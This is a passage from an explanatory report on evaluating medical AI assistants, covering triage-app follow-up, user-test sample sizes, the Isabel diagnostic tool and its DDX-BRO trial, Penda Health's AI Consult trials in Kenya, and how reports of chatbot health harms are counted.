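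Cotte and colleagues also report that only 5 of 207 people (2.4%) who chose less urgent care than they had planned later needed the emergency department, compared with 13 of 132 (9.8%) who went straight there and had to return. This is weak evidence of safety, because people who go straight to an emergency department are usually sicker, and at most 37 of the 207 had planned to go to one. CUF's records also miss admissions to public hospitals, where many of its patients go because private hospitals demand a large deposit.

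Missing users are a larger problem. The app invited 33,746 users, but the researchers know what only 721 (2.1%) of them did. Users had to share the report with CUF to join, and those who planned to stay at home had little reason to do so. Users whom the app wrongly reassured are therefore especially likely to be missing, as in the verification-bias example.

Cotte and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which members of the public chose the right level of care 53.2% of the time before using a symptom checker and 64.5% afterwards, with no increase in under-triage. Participants who used a general language model instead changed their minds less often, and their accuracy stayed about the same. An assistant that leads users through the right questions may therefore be more useful to them than one with more knowledge.

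### How to design a user test

Participants should resemble the people who will use the product, including those who read poorly. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey in which 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy. Written scenarios are the safest way to start, because a wrong answer harms nobody. Participants can then bring their own questions, as in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which recruited people with a recent health concern. Participants should type freely and see the finished product, with its usual warnings and buttons.

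Without a **control group**, as in the Ada study and Friedman's 1999 study of doctors, nobody can tell how many people would have reached the same decision anyway. The control group should use its ordinary sources. This has been harder to arrange since 2024, because search engines often put an AI summary above their results. Researchers can add a group that sees only plain links, as *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) did. To learn whether a new version is safer than the last, a company also needs a group using the old version.

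The main outcome should be the decision about care, with under-triage and over-triage reported separately. Researchers should save transcripts so they can see whether a failure began with the user's description, the assistant's reply or the user's reading of it. The test should also measure whether users notice bad advice. *Can You Tell Me?* designed its AI summary so that people who relied on it alone would answer wrongly more often. That is acceptable in a made-up scenario, provided participants learn the truth afterwards. With real patients, researchers should record what people do over the following weeks and try to reach everyone, especially those who stayed at home.

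**Sample size.** The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of responses each group needs:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Difference to detect | Responses needed per group |
|---|---|
| Right dispositions rise from 43% to 53% | 390 |
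| Right dispositions rise from 43% to 48% | 1,550 |
| Under-triage of emergencies falls from 20% to 10% | 200 emergencies |
| Under-triage of emergencies falls from 10% to 5% | 430 emergencies |

If one scenario in five is an emergency, the last row requires 2,150 responses per group. Two responses from the same person also provide slightly less information than two from different people.

The number of scenarios matters as much as the number of participants. Ten scenarios with 155 responses each and fifty with 31 each both give 1,550 responses, but the fifty scenarios cover many more of the ways people fall ill.

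Such a test is inexpensive. The Oxford team paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The doctors' time for writing scenarios and agreeing on the answers would probably cost more, but a company could reuse the scenarios for each new version of the assistant if it kept them out of the training data.

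## Test whether the assistant changes care: the record of Isabel

Tests with written scenarios can show whether an assistant improves decisions, but to find out whether it improves care, researchers have to put it into working clinics and follow the patients. Isabel is one of the few general diagnostic programs tested this way. In tests of the program alone, its list of possible diagnoses contained the right one about 89% of the time. But when doctors in four Swiss emergency departments used it in a randomised trial, their patients did no better than patients whose doctors did not use it.

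### A program that reminds doctors of diagnoses

Isabel is named after a three-year-old girl with chickenpox whose doctors missed necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection of the tissue under the skin. She spent four weeks in intensive care. Her parents had the idea for the program, and a British charity developed it as a free website to remind children's doctors of diagnoses they might have overlooked.

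Doctors using INTERNIST-I had to translate each case into the program's own vocabulary. Isabel accepts free text, such as "fever, vomiting, stiff neck". It compares those words with written descriptions of diseases, which at first came from paediatric textbooks, and returns the diseases that match best. By 2006 it covered more than 5,000 diseases (Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, 2006). It showed suggestions ten at a time, grouped by body system rather than ranked by likelihood, so the doctor had to judge which ones mattered. A company, Isabel Healthcare, took over the system in 2004 and charges for access. Its version for professionals, Isabel Pro, also covers adults.

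### How often the list contained the right diagnosis

The developers planned to test the list first, then its effect on doctors working through simulated cases, and finally its effect in real clinics.

In the first test, published in 2003, one of Isabel's developers typed in case summaries that other doctors had written. Isabel listed the expected diagnosis in 90 of 99 invented cases (91%). For real children from four hospital units, it listed the final diagnosis in 83 of 87 cases (95%). The developers had set aside 13 more children with vague final diagnoses such as "viral illness", because textbooks have no entry for them. Counting all 13 as misses would lower the result to 83%, which would be harsh, since in ten of them Isabel suggested something close, such as a particular virus. But a vague viral illness is a very common diagnosis in a children's clinic, so these patients belong in any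 estimate of the program's usefulness there.

*Performance of a Web-Based Clinical Diagnosis Support System for Internists* (Graber and Mathew, 2008) reports a test of Isabel on 50 consecutive adult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When an investigator typed in three to six key findings, the right diagnosis appeared among 30 suggestions in 48 cases (96%). The investigator already knew the diagnosis, which makes it much easier to pick the key findings. When the researchers pasted in the whole case history instead, Isabel listed the right diagnosis in 37 cases (74%). Isabel Healthcare lists both this test and the developers' first one among the accuracy studies on its *DDx Generator* page.

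Published cases may also be easier for the program than a hospital's own. In *"Asking Isabel" for Diagnostic Dilemmas in Pediatrics* (2013), Manicone, Stewart and colleagues tested Isabel at a children's hospital in Washington. Isabel's suggestions included the correct diagnosis for up to 81% of published puzzles but for at most 43% of cases from the hospital's weekly conferences.

The 89% figure comes from the 2016 review by Riches and colleagues, who pooled seven studies of Isabel. The 95% confidence interval was 83% to 94%, and the studies differed a lot. Isabel had the highest rate of any program in the review, where the average was 70%. Riches and colleagues call this measure "accurate diagnosis retrieval" rather than accuracy because it resembles sensitivity without specificity, so a program that listed every known disease would score 100%.

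The length of Isabel's list of suggested diagnoses therefore matters. In *Is language an issue?* (2023), Marcin, Lüthi and colleagues tested the German version of Isabel Pro on 50 textbook vignettes and 50 real emergency patients. The program listed the right diagnosis in 82% of cases, but gave 38 suggestions on average. The right diagnosis was among the first ten in 61% of cases and the first three in 37%.

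### What doctors did with the list

In the second stage of the developers' testing, 76 paediatricians and medical students worked through simulated cases online. They recorded their diagnoses and plans, saw ten suggestions from Isabel and could then revise what they had written. Across 751 attempts, the share that included the most likely diagnosis rose from 67.5% to 74.7%.

Two experts had also decided which diagnoses a safe assessment of each case must consider. Among the people who finished all 12 of their cases, the average number of cases with an important omission fell from 5.5 to 5.0. Their lists grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and the irrelevant ones doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. In one case the experts wanted doctors to consider meningitis, but a participant who hadn't thought of it left it out even after seeing it among Isabel's suggestions.

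The third stage took place at four British children's units in 2002 and 2003. Junior doctors could open Isabel whenever they were unsure of a diagnosis. Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, report how few consultations got as far as a possible benefit:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Children with a medical problem | 6,903 |
| Attempts to open Isabel | 595 |
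| Successful log-ins | 226 |
| Consultations with usable data | 177 |
| Cases with medical records for the experts to judge | 104 |
| Cases in which the doctor newly considered the child's final diagnosis | 3 |

Many attempts to use Isabel failed because of slow connections and a shortage of computers. In the 104 cases with records, doctors had left out a diagnosis the experts thought essential in 47 cases (45.2%) before using Isabel and 34 (32.7%) afterward. In another five cases, Isabel suggested the missing diagnosis but the doctor ignored it. There was no control group, but every diagnosis the doctors added was on Isabel's list, so simply thinking again probably doesn't explain the improvement.

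The 13 improved cases are evidence that Isabel changed what doctors thought, which is the third level of Fryback and Thornbury's ladder. No one knows whether any child fared better. Ramnarayan and colleagues say their design couldn't test whether an unsafe assessment would have led to harm. Two of the team, including the lead researcher, later held shares in the company.

Other before-and-after studies found similar results. Riches and colleagues pooled five of them, covering Isabel and older programs, and found that doctors' lists improved by 0.15 of a standard deviation, which they considered a small gain of uncertain clinical significance.

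### The DDX-BRO trial

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, went on to measure what happened to patients. Their trial, DDX-BRO, ran from June 2022 to June 2023. Introducing Isabel Pro means setting it up and training a whole department, so the researchers randomised departments rather than patients. Each of the four departments went through six periods, alternating between using Isabel Pro and working without it, and so contributed patients to both groups.

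The 1,204 patients were adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* (Marcin, Hautz and colleagues, 2023), the trial's protocol, explains that these complaints have many possible causes and no agreed diagnostic routine, unlike chest pain. A list of possible diagnoses should be most useful for patients like these.

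During the Isabel periods, a junior doctor took a history, examined the patient, typed the findings into Isabel and read its suggestions before deciding on further tests. Nurses reminded doctors who forgot. This largely solved the access problem that had undermined the British study, and doctors failed to use Isabel for only 40 of the 559 patients in the Isabel group.

The main outcome, "diagnostic quality risk", combined several events into one yes-or-no result. Patients met it if they died, needed unscheduled medical care or received a different diagnosis within 14 days, or if they were unexpectedly moved from a ward to intensive care within the first 24 hours. The staff who assessed these outcomes didn't know which patients' doctors had used Isabel.

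| Outcome | Without Isabel | With Isabel | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four events | 119 of 645 (18%) | 100 of 559 (18%) | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Death | 3 | 2 | n/a |
| Unexpected intensive care | 1 | 0 | n/a |
| Changed diagnosis | 60 of 640 (9%) | 41 of 556 (7%) | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled care | 68 of 645 (11%) | 67 of 559 (12%) | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |

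An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Given a composite rate of 18% without Isabel, the interval corresponds to a rate of about 14% to 23% with Isabel. The team had designed the trial to detect a fall of five percentage points, and the result just about rules out one that large. A fall or rise of two points is still possible.

DDX-BRO found no benefit from Isabel, but it also found no sign of serious harm. Serious adverse events affected 9% of patients with Isabel and 8% without, and the investigators attributed none of them to the study. One concern in the protocol was that rare diagnoses on the list might lead to expensive extra tests, but 40% of patients had a CT scan with Isabel and 38% without, and costs were about the same.

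Hautz and colleagues cite two earlier randomised trials that also found no effect on diagnosis. A trial of 10,663 patients in Belgium tested software that suggests laboratory tests, and a trial of about 1,900 patients tested a general decision-support tool.

### What the composite measures

Patients can return even after a good diagnosis, so two emergency consultants checked the composite by reading the full records of 50 patients who had a diagnostic quality risk and 50 who didn't. They found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the first group and 4% of the second. The composite and the record review agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.5).

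If these percentages hold across the whole trial, about 118 of the 219 patients with a diagnostic quality risk had a missed opportunity, as did about 39 of the other 985. The composite therefore identifies roughly three-quarters of missed opportunities, but nearly half of the patients it flags had none, so Isabel could hardly have helped them. Even if Isabel had prevented a fifth of the missed opportunities among flagged patients, the composite would have fallen only from 18% to about 16%, too small a change for this trial to detect reliably.

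A changed diagnosis is the part of the composite closest to a diagnostic error. But Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* that a diagnosis may change because the illness has developed. Two doctors who judged the same pairs of diagnoses agreed only moderately (kappa 0.4). When patients had no documented follow-up care, the researchers assumed the diagnosis had stayed the same. Some errors will have gone unrecorded, as with users reassured by a triage assistant, though probably in both groups.

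The team also lost touch with 60 patients in the control group and 36 in the Isabel group, and counted them as having no problem unless hospital records showed one. If those patients had problems as often as everyone else, and the records showed none of those problems, the rates would be about 20% without Isabel and 19% with it, and the conclusion would be the same.

### Two results to treat as exploratory

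More patients in the Isabel group needed unscheduled care within seven days (10% compared with 7%, an odds ratio of 1.60 with an interval from 1.05 to 2.45). This is weak evidence of harm, because the researchers tested 15 secondary outcomes, and 15 independent tests would produce at least one statistically significant result by chance more than half the time. The gap was also smaller at three days and at 14 days, and neither difference was statistically significant.

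Women's diagnoses changed less often with Isabel (7% compared with 13%), which might be evidence of benefit, while men's changed about equally often in both groups. Hautz and colleagues had planned to compare the sexes, but they describe the analysis as hypothesis-generating. They suggest that women may more often have non-specific symptoms, which are hard to diagnose. The evidence that the effect differed by sex was weak (p = 0.045), and women in the Isabel group didn't need unscheduled care any less often. A new trial could test either finding by naming it as the main outcome in advance.

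### How 89% can produce no effect

Isabel can help a patient only if the doctor's first diagnosis is wrong because the doctor didn't consider the right one. Isabel must then list the right diagnosis, the doctor must adopt it, and the change must make a difference to the patient.

The table follows 1,000 patients through these steps. The 10% rate of wrong first diagnoses is within the usual estimates of 5% to 15%, but the three 50% figures are invented for illustration.

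| Step | Share | If Isabel lists 89% | If Isabel lists 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis is wrong | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Doctor didn't consider the right one | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Isabel lists it | 89% or 47% | 45 | 24 |
| Doctor adopts it | 50% | 22 | 12 |
| Patient's outcome improves | 50% | 11 | 6 |

With the published 89%, Isabel would improve the outcome for 11 patients in 1,000, and the composite might fall from 18.0% to 16.9%. By the sample-size formula for user tests, detecting that fall would take about 19,000 patients in each group, before allowing for randomising whole departments. A perfect list would help 12 or 13 patients instead of 11, so a developer who worked only on the list would gain little. Persuading doctors to adopt every correct suggestion would help 22.

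The 47% comes from a small part of the German-language test, in which Marcin and colleagues tried Isabel on 19 patients whose emergency diagnosis had been wrong. Isabel listed the correct diagnosis for nine of them, and put it among the first five suggestions for four. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 68%. The 50 real patients in the main test were people whose emergency diagnosis had turned out to be right or nearly right, and Isabel listed the correct diagnosis for 76% of them.

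The second group matters more, because a doctor who has already made the right diagnosis doesn't need to find it on a list. Isabel's rate was plausibly lower in this group because the researchers took the findings from the emergency records, so if a doctor had failed to notice or write down an important symptom, Isabel didn't receive it either. The 89% and the 47% could both be true of the same hospital. If one diagnosis in ten were wrong, Isabel would reach 89% overall by listing the correct diagnosis in 47% of those cases and about 94% of the others.

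At 47%, the benefit falls to 6 patients in 1,000, and a trial would need about 64,000 in each group. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the 900 patients whose first diagnosis was right. In Friedman's 1999 study of two older programs, people lost about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. If Isabel led doctors away from the right diagnosis in 1% of those 900 patients, and half of those patients did worse as a result, the harm to four or five patients would cancel most of the benefit.

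Hautz and colleagues offer a related explanation. A vignette gives the doctor all the relevant information, so the only possible mistakes are in reasoning, and a list of diagnoses can correct some of those. In an emergency department, information arrives bit by bit while the doctor handles several patients and interruptions. The error may come from a question the doctor never asked or a tender spot the doctor never felt, and Isabel can't supply the missing information.

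The trial hasn't yet shown which step failed. The software logged every query and every list, and the researchers plan to report separately how often the list contained the diagnosis patients had after 14 days. A trial of any assistant should collect such data so that, if the result is null, developers can tell whether to improve the suggestions or the way doctors use them.

### Objections to the trial

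A senior doctor discussed every case with the junior doctor before the patient left the department. Hautz and colleagues note that pairs of doctors make better diagnoses than individuals, so the senior doctor may have caught errors that Isabel would otherwise have prevented. If that happened half the time, the number of patients in the example would fall from 11 to five or six. This is a good reason not to apply the result to a doctor working alone in a rural clinic, but it doesn't weaken the result for hospitals where such discussions are routine.

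Some doctors may have consulted Isabel only because the nurses insisted. Judging by the usage logs and questionnaires, doctors nearly always used it as intended. Leaving out the patients for whom they didn't use it made little difference to the result.

The researchers also excluded most of the 15,845 people they screened. To give Isabel its best chance, they chose patients whose symptoms were hard to diagnose, so the benefit for an average emergency patient would probably be smaller still. Isabel might do more for people whose illness has puzzled doctors for years. *Cracking the code* compared Isabel's suggestions with those of expert case conferences on suspected rare diseases, and found that the tool could help when clinicians filtered what they entered, but might not be effective by itself.

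The most important limit is that DDX-BRO tested one program, which matches symptoms to descriptions of diseases and can't hold a conversation. The University of Bern's press release, *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, makes a broader claim than the trial does, quoting Hautz as saying that "the AI available at the moment" won't solve the problem. By the time the trial appeared in 2025, that phrase also covered language models that can ask for a missing symptom and explain why a diagnosis fits. In the paper, Hautz and colleagues write that systems offering explanations or a structured conversation might have different effects.

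Researchers have also tested some of these newer systems on lists of diagnoses. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (Bridges, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Isabel Pro with ChatGPT-4 on 201 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians' lists earned the top quality score 29% of the time before they used AMIE, a diagnostic language model from Google, and 49% of the time with its help. That is a much larger improvement than doctors made with Isabel in the 2006 simulation, although the two studies scored the lists differently. A better list is only an intermediate step toward better care, so trials with patients are needed to establish how much they benefit.

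## Run trials and count harms after release

Language models do very well on written cases from African primary care. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* describes a Rwandan study in which leading models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Evidence from working clinics is less striking, and the most complete evidence comes from one assistant in Kenya.

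Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Since 2024 its clinicians have used AI Consult, a language-model assistant that comments on their notes during the visit. Researchers have evaluated it with an internal audit, a review of patient records, a comparison of clinicians with and without it, and a randomised trial. Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Clinical officers might gain more from a second opinion than the Swiss doctors who tried Isabel, because those doctors had a senior colleague to ask.

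### An audit and a larger review

The first version of AI Consult was a button in the electronic record. A clinician who clicked it sent the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got back comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Soon after the launch, Penda's own staff rated the responses in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85 responses scored 4 or 5, 14 scored 3 and none was unsafe. The remaining case had too few notes to judge. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful responses is about 3% when none is found in 99.

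A panel of Kenyan physicians later found a higher rate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. At that rate, an audit of 99 responses would find no harmful recommendations only about once in 3,000 tries, so the panel and the auditors probably applied different standards. The panel rated only 37 of the recommendations (2.5% of visits) as major safety concerns. If the auditors counted only problems that serious, they had about an 8% chance of finding none.

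In this review, clinicians seemed to adopt harmful advice more readily than good advice. Harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Only 22% of the beneficial advice (118 cases) led clinicians to fully or partly correct a risk to the patient in their first notes. In absolute terms, the tool still removed or reduced more risks than it added.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable. Clinicians had to change their notes to benefit from good advice, but many of the major concerns arose when the model endorsed a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who ignored the tool could therefore appear to have adopted its harmful advice. The ratings were also uneven across reviewers, one of whom flagged 10 of the 37 major concerns. The review is therefore weak evidence that clinicians prefer bad advice, but better evidence that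 they don't reliably catch it.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues from these data that high average performance, with 99% of responses agreeing with local guidelines, obscured rare harms. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice. But without a control group, nobody could tell whether the tool left patients better or worse off.

### Fewer errors in the notes

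Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025. The new version runs in the background and checks the notes whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. It then shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal, but they must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

Penda gave this version to half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without it across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

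These figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool and treatment errors in more than half. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the AI group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Most errors that reviewers see in notes apparently don't stop patients from recovering.

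A tool that checks notes may also improve the notes more than the care. If it reminds a clinician to record a temperature she has already taken, a reviewer sees one fewer omission, but the patient gets the same treatment. Ratings of the visits by GPT-4.1, a language model, showed even larger reductions in errors than the physicians' ratings did, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment.

### The randomised trial

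Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested the rebuilt tool in a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. Between April and July 2025, 52 clinical officers used AI Consult and 51 used the same electronic records without it. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in.

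The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as a return with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians judged each reported event, also without knowing the trial group.

| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
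| Hospital admission or death | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | n/a | n/a | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | n/a | n/a | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Antibiotics for patients with a fever | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) | n/a |

The notes and written treatment plans clearly improved, but there was no significant change in treatment failure or in the more concrete measures of care, such as correct antibiotic use, malaria prescriptions and new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

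There are several possible reasons. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so few could do better with it. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, which probably left less to improve than in an ordinary clinic. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned. Two weeks is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

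A clinic could still have a reason to keep the tool. It cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. The 4 cents covers only the use of the model, not building and maintaining the system.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult (2.2% of patients) than without it (2.0%), for a raw odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 suggests about a quarter fewer failures with the tool. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, reported a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw percentages. People who read only one of these could easily get the opposite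 impression from people who read the other.

The likely explanation is that the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, so a few busy officers could put most of a clinic's patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman have more treatment failures whoever treats them, the AI group will look worse in the raw totals.

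An invented example with two clinics of roughly these sizes shows the effect:

| Treatment failures | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,100 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 600 (1.5%) | 1 of 100 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 34 of 1,200 (2.8%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined figures suggest it increases them, because most of its patients are at the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Confirming this explanation would require the failure rates for each group at each clinic. The trial's model avoids the problem by allowing for differences between clinics. It also allows for differences between officers, so one busy officer with many failures doesn't dominate the result.

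The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it rests on only 196 treatment failures, or about two per officer. The estimated effect is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than a modest harm, though the trial didn't establish either. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they aren't independent because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

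### How clinicians responded to red alerts

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 (4.2%). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. It gave only 82 alerts a neutral or worse rating, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice it considered safe. The more common problem was therefore probably that clinicians did not use good advice, as in the earlier review.

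The 4.2% covers only visits in which the tool raised a red alert, so it is not the tool's overall error rate. A child with meningitis whose notes got a green signal wouldn't be counted. The developer of a triage assistant would miss the same kind of error by never following up the people it reassured. To estimate how often AI Consult misses something dangerous, the panel would also need to review a random sample of visits with green signals.

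### How many patients a safety trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues write in the trial's summary that assistance from the model "was safe", but they warn later in the paper that the absence of a difference in serious events isn't evidence that the groups were equally safe. The warning is the better guide because, with 14 events against 17, the interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94. The tool could therefore have cut hospital admissions and deaths by more than two-thirds or nearly doubled them.

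The researchers attributed none of the serious events to AI Consult. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 attributable events per 10,000 patients. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so that rate would mean about 230 such events a year.

Suppose that a new trial aims to detect a rise in serious events from 0.35% to 0.5%. The sample-size formula for user tests gives:

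**n = 7.85 × [0.0035 × 0.9965 + 0.005 × 0.995] ÷ 0.0015² ≈ 29,500**

That is the number of patients per group if each one provides independent information. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds a little less. The Penda team allowed for this by multiplying its sample size by 1.5, and it assumed that it would lose touch with 10% of patients:

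| Step | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Independent patients | 29,500 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 for clustering | 44,300 |
| Divided by 0.9 for patients lost to follow-up | 49,200 |

The two groups would need about 98,000 patients in total, ten times as many as the trial enrolled. Enrolling them at the same pace would take more than two years. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

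Penda couldn't solve the problem just by enrolling more patients under the same 103 officers. The multiplier depends on the number of patients per officer, m, and on how similar their outcomes are, ρ:

**Multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

With 90 patients per officer, a multiplier of 1.5 means that ρ is about 0.0056. With 950 patients per officer, the multiplier would be more than 6. However many patients the officers saw, they could never provide more information than 103 ÷ 0.0056, or about 18,000 independent patients, and the trial needs 59,000. It would therefore need roughly 1,100 officers with 90 patients each. (If officers differ less in serious events than in treatment failures, fewer would be enough.)

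### Two views of the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better care, using 660 visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.

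The physician later compared the two versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which. Because nobody treated patients according to either plan, the study can't show whether the model improved anyone's health. But each physician had met the patient and could notice problems the notes left out.

In 59 selected cases, academic physicians who only read the notes found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than in the originals. For the same cases, the on-site physicians' ratings showed a difference of only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Across all the cases that the on-site physicians rated blind, the difference was about 1 point.

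The on-site physicians weren't necessarily right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academics may have had a better sense of the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment.

Laboratory tests gave little evidence that the model helped. After reading its comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one (about 4%) was positive, whereas the study's own screening found anaemia in about 11% of patients. The comments also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the health worker removed the test but kept the drug, although the model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment.

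The health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Having a clinician approve each suggestion therefore did little to filter out the less useful ones.

### Other trials

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing what to measure. Deaths matter more to patients than changes in notes or decisions, but they are harder to attribute to the model because they have many other causes.

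Many trials measure outcomes that are easier to assess than harm. In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, 2026), 42 South Korean dialysis patients completed a four-week trial comparing two chatbots with standard care. Patients whose chatbot used their own clinical data reported fewer unmet information needs than those with a general version, but the difference from standard care wasn't statistically significant. MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* describes a planned American trial of language-model support for 1,000 intensive-care patients, with medical errors as the main outcome.

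Trials can detect benefits to patients, as they have with other kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of software that reads heart tracings and warns doctors about patients at high risk of death. Among 15,965 hospital patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors received the warnings, compared with 4.3% when they didn't.

That trial had two advantages over Penda's. Deaths alone were about twelve times as common in its control group as hospital admissions and deaths combined in Penda's. It also randomised individual patients, so it didn't need extra patients to allow for clustering. A language-model assistant might likewise be easier to test on very ill patients, with one specific kind of warning.

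### What reports of harm can show

Consumer assistants reach far more people than AI Consult. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Much of what the public knows about harm to these users comes from individual cases.

Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* retells one of the best-known cases. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question, and none repeated the mistake.

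Other cases reach the public through the courts and the press. Two CBS News stories, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* and *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, describe lawsuits from 2026 whose claims are allegations rather than findings. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 news articles about psychiatric harm, but they covered only 36 people, so counting articles would nearly double the number of cases.

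Regulators' databases could give a fuller count, but they mostly cover medicines and medical devices. In Britain, anyone can use the Yellow Card scheme to report a wrong diagnosis caused by a medical device, as *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* explains. The American equivalent for devices is MAUDE. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched it by manufacturer and device name. Such a search will miss a general chatbot that isn't on the list of devices, even if it has harmed someone.

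Many assistants aren't legally medical devices. *Emerging shadow health systems* explains that in the European Union, a product like ChatGPT Health then falls mainly under general consumer law, which has no safety standards for health chatbots yet. Kenya's regulator decided that even AI Consult was outside its scope. Regulators can still warn the public, as France's medicines agency, ANSM, did about AI advice on treatments in *Médicaments et traitements*, but warnings don't provide a count of harms.

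### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

**Reports = consultations × harm rate × share of harms reported**

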